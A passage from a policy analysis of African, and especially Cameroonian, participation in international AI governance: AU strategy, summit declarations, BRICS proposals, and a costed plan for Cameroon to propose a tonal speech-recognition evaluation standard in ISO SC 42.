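- use of the AU's own seat in the G20;
- bids by member states to host global AI meetings.

A much more ambitious proposal would have a regional ethics board review applications from research groups that want to build large AI systems with significant effects on African societies. Most such systems come from American and Chinese companies, and the strategy gives them no reason to apply.

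The strategy is not binding, and member states keep the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out. When the AU adopted it, six countries had their own AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The annex names ten others, not including Cameroon, that had taken significant steps.

### What the AU has funded and carried out

The strategy's first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up institutions, writing national strategies, raising money and training staff. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. It is therefore too early to expect many finished projects, but the institutions should exist by now.

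The AU Commission has set up an advisory group on AI, governance, peace and security, and in February 2026 African leaders named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the AU's champion for AI and digital health. People from more than 40 African countries attended an AU policy dialogue in 2025, according to AU-PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*.

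Other parts of the strategy were behind schedule in April 2026, when the AU's Peace and Security Council, which has 15 member states and deals with conflicts, held a ministerial meeting on AI. In its *Communiqué* (2026), the council asked the Commission to "expedite" an African Fund for AI and told it to explore creating a centre of excellence. It also asked member states to speed up their work on the strategy.

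The strategy's section on raising money contains no figures. The strategy proposes that AI in Africa rely mainly on African governments and companies, so that control stays on the continent, but it also calls finance from Africa's private sector "insignificant".

The largest sums on offer come from outside the AU. In February, the African Development Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and private partners launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi, aiming to arrange $1 billion a year for a decade. By October a UNDP delegation was visiting the bank to move the initiative "from launch to delivery", according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank and UNDP Advance Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026), an article supplied by the bank. The bank expects the initiative to contribute to 25 million new jobs by 2035. The planned $10 billion comes to only $400 a job, so either other investors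 will pay for most of these jobs or the estimate is far too high.

In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). His proposal suggests that the AU's fund is not yet working.

A small share of this money would be enough to improve Africa's part in rule-making. If a full-time standards expert with a travel budget costs $100,000 a year, one for each of Africa's 54 UN members would cost $5.4 million, about half a per cent of the billion dollars that the bank and UNDP hope to arrange annually.

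### The unfinished common position

The AU first proposed studying a common African stance on AI in 2019, according to the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge. In March 2025, the Peace and Security Council called for a Common African Position and an African Charter on AI, as Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence: Governance, Peace and Security in Africa* reports. In April 2026, the Council asked the Commission to speed up its work on the position, but no finished version appears to be public.

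The AU has managed this before on a related subject. On 31 January 2024, the same Council adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, which the AU then submitted to a UN working group on digital security, according to Digital Watch's *African Union submits position on international law to OEWG*. The position covers subjects such as sovereignty and states' duty to prevent harm from their territory. Governments can agree on such principles without deciding whose companies will lose business, but that decision is harder to avoid with AI standards or procurement rules.

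The planned AI position would also suit some negotiations better than others. It covers AI's impact on "peace, security, democracy and development", but the UN Dialogue in New York may not discuss military AI, so African delegations could use the parts on democracy and development there. For SC 42, they would need detailed technical comments instead.

There is no clear case so far of African states negotiating as a bloc on AI. The closest example was in February 2026, when Uruguay defended the UN's scientific panel on AI on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, to which nearly all African states belong, though Tunisia abstained in the vote on the panel's members. The AU signed the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit, and the ITU credited the AU with helping to shape the outcome, but this was the AU Commission acting for the continent rather than 54 governments keeping to a common position.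 The 13 African countries that signed WAICO's treaty did so individually.

Smaller groups may reach joint positions first. In November, East African Community ministers had a draft regional AI strategy to consider, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026). Three of the five African countries on the earlier public list of SC 42's voting members belong to that community: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Uganda. Their experts could divide up the drafts and submit matching comments without waiting for the rest of Africa. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe, 2026), a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, argues that African states need stronger regional and national responses in addition to global governance.

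In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, an analysis for the Addis Ababa think tank Amani Africa, Dersso and Habu (2026) warn that the AU's various bodies could adopt incompatible AI policies. Two AU documents already seem to conflict. The continental strategy favours rules for moving data across borders so that African researchers can pool it, while the Peace and Security Council's communiqué supports data localisation, which usually means keeping data inside a country. The two are compatible if "local" means anywhere in Africa, but that definition would have to be made explicit.

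### A developing country as host

India instead sought influence by hosting the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in the series of global AI summits that began at Bletchley and the first in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

The earlier summits had focused heavily on the risks of the most advanced models and on voluntary safety commitments, while India put economic growth, social inclusion and practical uses first, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India organised the work under seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, science and access to AI resources. Safety fell under one of them, secure and trusted AI.

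The New Delhi declaration also had more government signatories than the earlier summit declarations. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, three of them African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). The Week counted 61 signatories in Paris. The list published with the New Delhi declaration has 87 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government information page, gives a total of 91, so two more may have joined later.

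| UN regional group | Countries | Signed in New Delhi | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 12 | 22% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 24 | 44% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 25 | 86% |

Four times as many African countries signed as at Bletchley, but more than three-quarters of the continent's countries still did not. Cameroon, Nigeria and South Africa are not among the signatories, and neither is the AU. The summit was meant to bring in the Global South, but Western countries took part at nearly four times the African rate. Distance, cost and a lack of interest in a text with no legal force may explain some of this.

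The declaration commits its signatories to almost nothing. In the text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) produced, the word "voluntary" appears ten times. Governments "take note of" most of the summit's new projects, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without endorsing it. The projects include:

- a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources;
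- the Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another;
- the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice;
- a network of scientific institutions that would pool their AI research capacity.

The Trusted AI Commons could be useful to a small regulator that wants to test a model before buying it. But the words "governance", "standards" and "developing countries" do not appear in the declaration. The United States could therefore reject global governance of AI at the summit and still sign. Britain also signed in New Delhi, and both countries had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier.

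India therefore gained a wide audience for its priorities, partly because it did not ask any government to accept a rule. European governments also had some chance to influence the wording, because the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, gave their delegations a revised draft more than a week before the summit. India presumably sent the draft to other invited governments, but a ministry with one AI official could have done little with it in that time.

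Hosting gave India a large part in setting the agenda but did much less for the other developing countries, which came as guests, as they had in Britain and France. The AU's advice that its members bid to host such events therefore makes sense, though few of them could afford a summit on this scale.

### BRICS and Xi's open-source offer

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It has also admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders' July 2025 declaration from Rio de Janeiro lists ten partner countries, including Nigeria and Uganda (BRICS, 2025). Cameroon is neither a member nor a partner.

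At Rio, the BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance. Sun (2025), in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, described it for CGTN as their first consensus document on the subject. The statement calls for global governance that addresses the needs of all countries, "especially those of the Global South", respects sovereignty, and operates under the UN Charter and national regulatory frameworks. The leaders also supported open-source AI and a leading role for the UN, as Cardoso (2025) reported in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*.

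D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who hosted the meeting, said AI must not be "a privilege for the few". The members include both China and India, so any agreement among them on AI has some value. But the statement is not binding, and because it emphasizes sovereignty and national rules, no member gave the others a say over its own companies.

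India hosted the next BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. On the first day, Xi Jinping proposed a BRICS initiative on using AI to modernise industry, according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026). On the second day, he announced five more. These were China's own proposals, unlike the 2025 joint statement.

The first of the five concerned open-source AI. China would take the lead in creating a BRICS open-source community, support joint work on large language models and run training courses, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI To Smart Manufacturing* (2026), which relied on a post by the Chinese embassy's Xu Feihong. The embassy used the word "community", but the Chinese text in Caixin has *zhuanqu*, a dedicated area or section, and Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) uses "zone". A community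 might let Brazilian or Ethiopian developers help decide what it works on, whereas a dedicated section of a website, one ordinary meaning of *zhuanqu*, could simply be a place to download Chinese models.

Elsewhere in the plan, Xi offered to help BRICS countries build smart factories and develop standards for them. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) reports that he also proposed an alliance of engineers with mutual recognition of professional standards. In the same speech, he called for all countries to take part in making international rules. Factory standards written with Chinese help would probably suit Chinese machinery, but a country that sent its own engineers to help draft them could gain the experience that African national bodies lack in SC 42.

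Other governments had some reason to be careful about the open-source offer, because Beijing was considering curbs on its own models at the time, according to *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026). India had not responded when the Hindi newspaper Jagran described the proposal as an answer to Donald Trump's restrictions (*BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन*, 2026).

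### Diverging interests

India's hesitation is understandable. It proposed a path between Washington and Beijing at its own summit in February, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026). Indian companies that build AI models would also have to compete with free Chinese ones. Cameroon has no comparable industry to protect, so it would mostly benefit from a free model that works in French, provided somebody there can run it. The two governments could therefore want opposite things from a BRICS platform, even if they agree that AI should be affordable.

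The pattern of signatures is just as uneven.

| Country | New Delhi declaration | WAICO treaty | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Signed | Signed | Member |
| India | Signed | Not on the list | Member |
| South Africa | Not on the list | Signed | Member |
| Ethiopia | Signed | Signed | Member |
| Egypt | Signed | Not on the list | Member |
| Nigeria | Not on the list | Not on the list | Partner |
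| Kenya | Signed | Signed | Neither |
| Cameroon | Not on the list | Signed | Neither |

Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal and Tanzania are the only five African countries on both lists of signatories. Another 15 are on one list, and 34 are on neither. A country can sign both texts, so the lists do not represent rival camps. Still, if African countries had a common plan for AI diplomacy, their choices would probably have been more consistent.

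Software exporters and importers also disagree about what a supplier should have to reveal. In its April communiqué, the AU's Peace and Security Council supported technology transfer and "disclosure of source code". With both, an importer could check a system and maintain it without the seller. Software companies generally resist disclosing their code, and India has many of them. The New Delhi declaration instead recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security. Ethiopia signed the declaration in February and chaired the AU meeting in April. It may see no conflict between the two texts, but in a negotiation over binding rules it would have to choose between required disclosure and voluntary measures.

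Governments also differ over how soon to regulate. India's agenda put growth and adoption first, which is close to Nambaryn Enkhbayar's argument in Shanghai that regulation should not come at the very beginning. At the AU meeting, Algeria's minister for start-ups, Noureddine Ouadah, asked for an integrated AI governance framework for the continent, according to APS's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026). Such a framework could help start-ups, because a young company can sell abroad more easily under one set of rules than under dozens.

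At the same meeting, Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, made a narrower proposal for African systems to monitor and respond quickly to AI-related threats, especially the manipulation of information, according to APA News' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*. Governments could set these up without agreeing on a general AI law. The AU could do both, but it has few staff and little money, so it matters which it does first.

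Dersso and Habu think the Council has moved since 2024 from enthusiasm about AI to a more realistic view of its risks. They want it to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, data centres' use of energy and water, job losses, and the misuse of facial recognition. A common position on facial recognition will be especially difficult to reach because several African governments have bought surveillance systems and would have to approve any joint text restricting such systems.

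## Cameroon's own capacity to take part

A joint African position would still need people in each capital who can read a draft and argue about it. Cameroon has a minister who wants developing countries to help set AI standards, and a standards agency that can vote on ISO's enquiry drafts. But the country's AI strategy is unfinished, it has no AI law, and no Cameroonian expert appears in the published lists of people who lead SC 42's work. Poverty explains some of this, though taking part in the work on one AI standard would cost the government very little.

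### A strategy still in draft

Libom Li Likeng presented a National AI Strategy at consultations in Yaoundé in July 2025. Cameroon Online's *Cameroon Unveils Seven-Pillar AI Strategy to Become Africa’s Leading Hub by 2040* reported that the country had launched the strategy, but *Cameroon discusses national AI strategy* (Atabong, 2025) more accurately called it a draft that officials were still fine-tuning. The government promised to put the meeting's recommendations into national policy (Tih, 2025, *Cameroon Maps Path to National AI Strategy After Two-Day Conference*).

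A year later the strategy was still a draft. Prime Minister Joseph Dion Ngute chaired a cabinet meeting on AI on 30 July 2026, two weeks after Cameroon signed WAICO's treaty. The communiqué, printed in Cameroon Tribune's *Artificial Intelligence: PM Instructs Completion Of National Strategy* (2026), described the strategy as "currently being developed". Its end date is also unclear. In *Cameroon presentation on WSIS+20 Outcomes Implementation*, a set of slides on the country's digital commitments to the UN, the posts ministry calls it the strategy for 2025–2035, but the draft's main targets are for 2040.

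*Cameroon's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (SNIA)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists the draft's seven pillars: governance, data infrastructure, multilingual AI, edge computing (small data centres close to users), training, innovation and regional cooperation. The government wants Cameroon to be Africa's leading AI hub by 2040, with AI adding 0.8 to 1.2 per cent to GDP. It also plans to train 60,000 specialists, 40 per cent of them women, and create 12,000 direct jobs, according to Njoya (2025) in *Cameroon Eyes 60,000 AI Experts Trained by 2040, But Digital Barriers Remain*.

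Training 60,000 people at a rate of 4,000 a year would take 15 years, so the target allows no delay. It also implies five trainees for every direct job. Some of the rest will use AI in ordinary work, but others will presumably emigrate. The African Union already blames brain drain for part of the continent's weakness in AI talks. Ntoubia and Atangana, writing for the Nkafu Policy Institute, a Cameroonian think tank, see strong political commitment in the targets but significant structural obstacles to meeting them.

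The draft proposes a Cameroonian AI Authority, a Presidential Council on AI and a framework law. For now, ministries handle the work, and at least two have plans. At the July cabinet meeting, the research minister, Madeleine Tchuinte, presented ten priorities of her own, along with a roadmap and funding proposals. The priorities include a national high-performance computing centre.

The strategy has no public budget. The nearest figure is 250 billion CFA francs (about €380 million) for the digital programme in Cameroon's national development strategy, which runs to 2030 and covers far more than AI.

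So far the government has mostly held meetings and courses. Public-sector regulators received AI training in January 2025. The research ministry opened a five-day AI workshop in June 2026, according to Cameroon Tribune's *Pioneer MINRESI AI Week* (2026). The same month, officials from the posts ministry discussed a National Digital Transformation Academy with a group called Horizon Cameroun, according to Hilton's *Cameroon Eyes AI-Driven Future* (2026). In its slides, the ministry advises readers to distinguish the strategy's targets from results.

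Almost none of this concerns taking part in international standards work. The OECD's summary mentions standards only for connecting government computer systems. In the English communiqué, the minister called for "the adoption of common standards", which sounds closer to her speech in Shanghai. But the French version, in Cameroon Tribune's *Intelligence artificielle*, has *règles communes* (common rules), so she may only have meant that Cameroonian ministries should follow the same rules.

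### Data protection without an AI law

Cameroon adopted a general law on personal data in December 2024 and gave organisations 18 months, until June 2026, to comply. The Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications says the country now has a legal framework but must still strengthen its institutions, compliance and accountability.

Cameroon has no equivalent law for AI. In July, the minister told the cabinet that the country needed a legal framework to define responsibilities, protect data and safeguard public order. The last aim deserves some caution, because the government cut off the internet in the English-speaking regions for about three months during protests in 2017. An AI law written in the same spirit could strengthen the state's control over information without giving citizens much protection from the state.

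### Networks, computers and people

The table combines the ministry's figures with two indices. One is the IMF's index of AI readiness, which appears in Cameroon Online's report. The other, by the Ayre Think Tank, rates how well Commonwealth countries prepare people aged 15 to 29 for AI, according to Cameroun24's *Cameroun : l’IA pourrait rapporter 1 milliard de dollars à l’économie*.

| Measure | Cameroon | Comparison |
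|---|---|---|
| People using the internet, 2024 | 46.3% | National target: 80% |
| People within reach of a 4G network | 75.4% | |
| Fibre-optic cable | Over 20,000 km | National target: 25,000 km |
| Submarine cable systems in operation | 4 | |
| UN index of online government, 2024 | 0.4294 | Africa 0.4247; world 0.6382 |
| IMF index of AI readiness, as reported in 2025 | 0.34 out of 1 | |
| Ayre index of young people's AI readiness, 2026 | 44.9 out of 100 | 29th of 56 countries |

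At least 29 per cent of Cameroonians live within reach of 4G but do not use the internet. Lack of electricity is one obstacle. The World Bank estimates that roughly seven in ten people had power in 2022, and a much smaller share in rural areas. The ministry lists energy among its main constraints, and under the draft strategy, solar microgrids would power 15 regional computing sites.

Cameroon has some modern computing. The local company ST Digital runs a data centre in Douala with AI equipment and a "sovereign cloud", which keeps data under national control. The centre is Tier 3, so engineers can service it without shutting it down. The minister visited in July 2025 and said the company could become a strategic partner, according to Investir au Cameroun's *Cameroon Taps ST Digital to Lead National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). The country's AI computing capacity is not public,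 but the plan for a national centre suggests that researchers do not have enough.

There also seems to be no reliable count of Cameroon's AI researchers. A national catalogue of people and organisations working on AI, launched in Yaoundé on 3 December (Cameroon Tribune's *Innovation numérique*), may eventually provide one.

These shortages would make it very hard to build a competitive AI model, but they do not explain Cameroon's absence from SC 42. Uganda scored 47 on the Ayre index, barely more than Cameroon, and was on the committee's earlier public list of voting members. Nigeria and Kenya scored higher, at 54.5 and 48.7, but were not on it.

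### Three bodies, one vote in ISO

Three public bodies would do most of Cameroon's work abroad. The posts ministry leads on digital policy and speaks at international meetings. After Shanghai, its minister attended the Global AI and Digital Summit in Seoul in October, according to Cameroon Tribune's *Développement économique*. The telecommunications regulator, ART, has the technical background for the ITU's study groups. The national standards agency, ANOR, casts the country's vote in ISO.

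ANOR, the agency that would have to join SC 42, answers to the industry ministry, so Libom Li Likeng does not control it. Meeting her demand therefore depends partly on a colleague who was not in Shanghai. The posts ministry acknowledges a coordination problem. It says that AI, data and cybersecurity currently involve different institutions, and it wants a more formal mechanism to connect national priorities with regional and global commitments.

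Attendance figures are scarce. Cameroon was not on SC 42's earlier list of voting members. There is no public count of the Cameroonians who take part in AI work at the ITU, so it would be unfair to assume there are none.

ANOR has at least shown that it can join a technical committee. ANSI's *Participation ISO/PC 305 Sustainable Non-sewered Sanitation Systems* lists it as a participant in ISO's work on toilets that work without sewers. The American and Senegalese standards bodies shared the secretariat under a twinning arrangement. At least 17 African countries, including Senegal, took part, compared with five on the SC 42 list.

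This is only one committee, and some listed participants may have said very little. But African agencies probably joined in such numbers because toilets without sewers matter in their countries and because an African body helped run the work. SC 42 has only an American secretariat. A twinned secretariat for one of its groups, or an AI subject with obvious African uses, might attract more African agencies than another general appeal for inclusion.

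### Who built the networks

Huawei built much of Cameroon's fibre backbone with loans from the Export-Import Bank of China. Its former submarine cable business laid cables from Cameroon to Nigeria and Brazil, and the state-owned Camtel co-owns the cable to Brazil with China Unicom. Huawei has also supplied video surveillance to the police.

China is not the only foreign supplier or lender. The main mobile operators belong to France's Orange and South Africa's MTN, and the World Bank finances PATNUC, the programme through which the ministry is expanding its digital infrastructure. Camtel has also held talks with Amazon Web Services, as Cameroun24 reported in July.

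None of this obliges Cameroon to support a Chinese proposal in ISO or WAICO. Routers and cables follow international telecommunications standards and will carry traffic for an American or French AI model as well as a Chinese one. The pressure is indirect and comes from maintenance contracts and Cameroon's wish to stay on good terms with a lender.

Cameroon's finances add to that pressure. Public debt is moderate, at 43 per cent of GDP, but debt payments should take about 17 per cent of tax revenue over the next three budget years, according to the IMF (2026). These payments cover all lenders and every kind of project, so they do not measure Chinese influence. But they leave the government little money to replace working equipment when a better standard appears.

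Cameroon's freedom to take a position therefore depends on the subject. Cameras that the police already own might not meet a strict standard on facial recognition, so both the supplier and the interior ministry might object to one. The country probably has no large system to protect in speech recognition for Cameroonian languages, so it can ask for what it wants there.

### Whether Cameroonians have a say

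The government argues that Cameroon must adopt AI without becoming dependent on others. The minister told the cabinet that the main difficulties included foreign technology, poor use of national data and the digital divide, and called for a "controlled acceleration". Afterwards she said adopting AI was no longer optional, because the president had decided that Cameroon would not be "a passive follower", according to Cameroon Tribune's *Artificial Intelligence: Gov’t Engages On Harnessing* (2026).

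According to this account, the president sets the direction. The communiqué likewise presents WAICO membership as a sign of his interest in AI. Neither text mentions a public debate about the treaty.

The government held national consultations on AI in 2024 and 2025, and according to the OECD's entry, experts, interested groups and the public took part. But in its introduction to *Ancrer l'IA en Afrique*, an opinion piece by the AI researcher Ngombi Oum, the website Vitrine du Cameroun complained that the participants were the usual insiders, who turn up at every conference whatever the subject. It also accused the organisers of turning a scientific question into propaganda.

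That description is hostile, but the posts ministry's slides partly support it. They list the national Internet Governance Forum and similar meetings as possible channels for consultation and feedback, but add that these are "not yet effective". The minister, who objects to receiving standards from abroad without a say, has therefore not yet given Cameroonians an effective say in what she asks for.

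In *Pour une gouvernance éthique publique de l'intelligence artificielle au Cameroun* (Cameroon Tribune, November 2026), Ngono is friendlier to the government but wants more from it. Ngono argues that before a public office deploys an AI system, it should have to explain why it needs the system, what data the system relies on, what risks it poses to citizens, who is responsible for its decisions and how people can challenge them. Ngono also wants researchers, civil society and ordinary citizens to take part in the debate, and Cameroon to help build African AI governance instead of copying foreign models.

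Young Cameroonians are divided about AI. In the survey data that the Ayre Think Tank used, 35.2 per cent expected AI mainly to benefit the country and 36.6 per cent thought it could do more harm than good. A delegation that speaks abroad only about access to AI leaves out the second group's worries.

Cameroon is a little more open about its domestic technical regulations. It notifies the World Trade Organization of proposed regulations, and interested parties normally have 60 days to comment, according to the International Trade Administration. But the government publishes no yearly list of the regulations it plans, so a Cameroonian charity has to notice a draft in time to comment. The procedure also doesn't cover the votes Cameroon casts in Geneva.

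A national mirror committee would help Cameroon take part. In such a committee, local experts study an international committee's drafts and agree on the country's position. India's standards bureau, BIS, uses one for SC 42. If ANOR set one up, it could invite universities, companies and associations of language speakers, and publish a short summary of each position. That would give at least some citizens a say in the positions Cameroon takes abroad.

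### A standard for speech technology

Speech technology is a good first subject. Cameroon has more than 250 languages, and many people who speak one of them cannot read it. The draft strategy already includes collecting voice data and building a language model called "GPT Cameroon". A standard could prevent a supplier from claiming a product works in a local language when it works only under easy conditions.

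Engineers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Many Cameroonian languages are tonal, which means that pitch can distinguish two words with the same consonants and vowels. Suppose a speech recognition system transcribes ten spoken words with every letter correct but the wrong tone marks on three words. A supplier could honestly advertise an error rate of zero if the test ignores tone marks, or 30 per cent if it counts them.

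Cameroon could therefore propose requiring tests in tonal languages to report the error rate both with and without tone marks. People often leave these marks out in everyday writing, so a system that ignores them may be fine for text messages but dangerous for a clinic's records. Reporting both figures would let buyers choose a system that suits their use. Cameroon might also ask testers to name the dialects of the people they recorded.

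The proposal would probably go to a joint group that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 runs with TC 37, ISO's committee on language and terminology. In September 2025, SC 42 planned to bring the group's text on evaluating language systems, project 23282, to a ballot within about a year. It also planned to propose a project on corpora, the collections of text or recordings that developers use to train and test such systems. Voice commands may concern SC 35, the committee on user interfaces, which ISO lists among those with access to SC 42's documents. ANOR would first need to find out which project is still open.

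| Route | What Cameroon would need | Probable time |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on the evaluation text during its enquiry ballot | A linguist, a speech engineer and a page of technical reasons | 3 months |
| Help draft the corpus standard | Membership of SC 42 or TC 37, regular experts and sample recordings | About 3 years |
| Propose a separate standard | The same, plus two-thirds support in the ballot and experts from at least five members | 4 to 5 years |

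The longer estimates are based on ISO/IEC 42001, which took 38 months from project approval to publication. A separate standard would need perhaps another year to gather recordings and find allies. The first route needs by far the fewest resources, but the ballot may already have closed. If so, Cameroon would have to wait for the standard's review or try the second route.

Over three years, the second route might cost about $170,000. The salaries and prices below are rough assumptions.

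| Item | Assumption | Three-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linguist and speech engineer | Both half-time, $15,000 a year each | $90,000 |
| Coordinator at ANOR | Half-time, $8,000 a year | $24,000 |
| Travel | One person, two meetings a year, $4,000 a trip | $24,000 |
| Test recordings | 60 transcribed hours in three languages | $20,000 |
| Mirror committee and copies of standards | $4,000 a year | $12,000 |
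| **Total** | | **$170,000** |

The three-year project would cost roughly 95 million CFA francs in total. The table leaves out ISO's membership fee, which Cameroon already pays and which depends on the size of its economy and trade. *Budget citoyen 2026*, a guide from the finance ministry's budget directorate (DGB), lists a 2026 budget of 84.7 billion francs for the presidency alone, and the project's total is about a thousandth of that. Even if the estimate is too low by half, Cameroon can afford the project without a Chinese grant or the UN's proposed fund.

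Finding the people would be harder. Besides the technical skills that any SC 42 expert needs, they must know a local language's sound system and stay for three years. Because Cameroon has two official languages, it can look in both French-speaking and English-speaking universities. Masakhane, a volunteer network of researchers who build language tools for Africa, would also be a sensible place to recruit, since it has worked on Ghomala', a language of western Cameroon. India's BIS already recruits academics for such work.

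The experts would also need a legal way to collect the recordings. A recognisable voice is normally personal data, so they would have to tell speakers who will keep the files, whether a foreign company may train a model on them and how to withdraw. It would be worth settling those terms before the first interview, because Cameroon could hardly take back recordings that other laboratories had already copied.

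Cameroon could find allies among countries with similar languages. Fulfulde, spoken in northern Cameroon, belongs to a family of dialects that extends from Senegal to Sudan, and tonal languages are common in Nigeria, Ghana, China and Vietnam. The joint group already has a South African convenor. A Chinese expert might well support the clause on tones, since Mandarin is tonal, and a British expert would have no obvious reason to oppose it.

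The group could accept the requirement even if Cameroon never won a vote, because experts settle most wording by consensus. But someone has to draft it, test it on real recordings and explain it at the meeting. ANOR could begin by asking SC 42's secretariat for membership and nominating two people. Neither step requires a finished AI strategy, a new law or a data centre.
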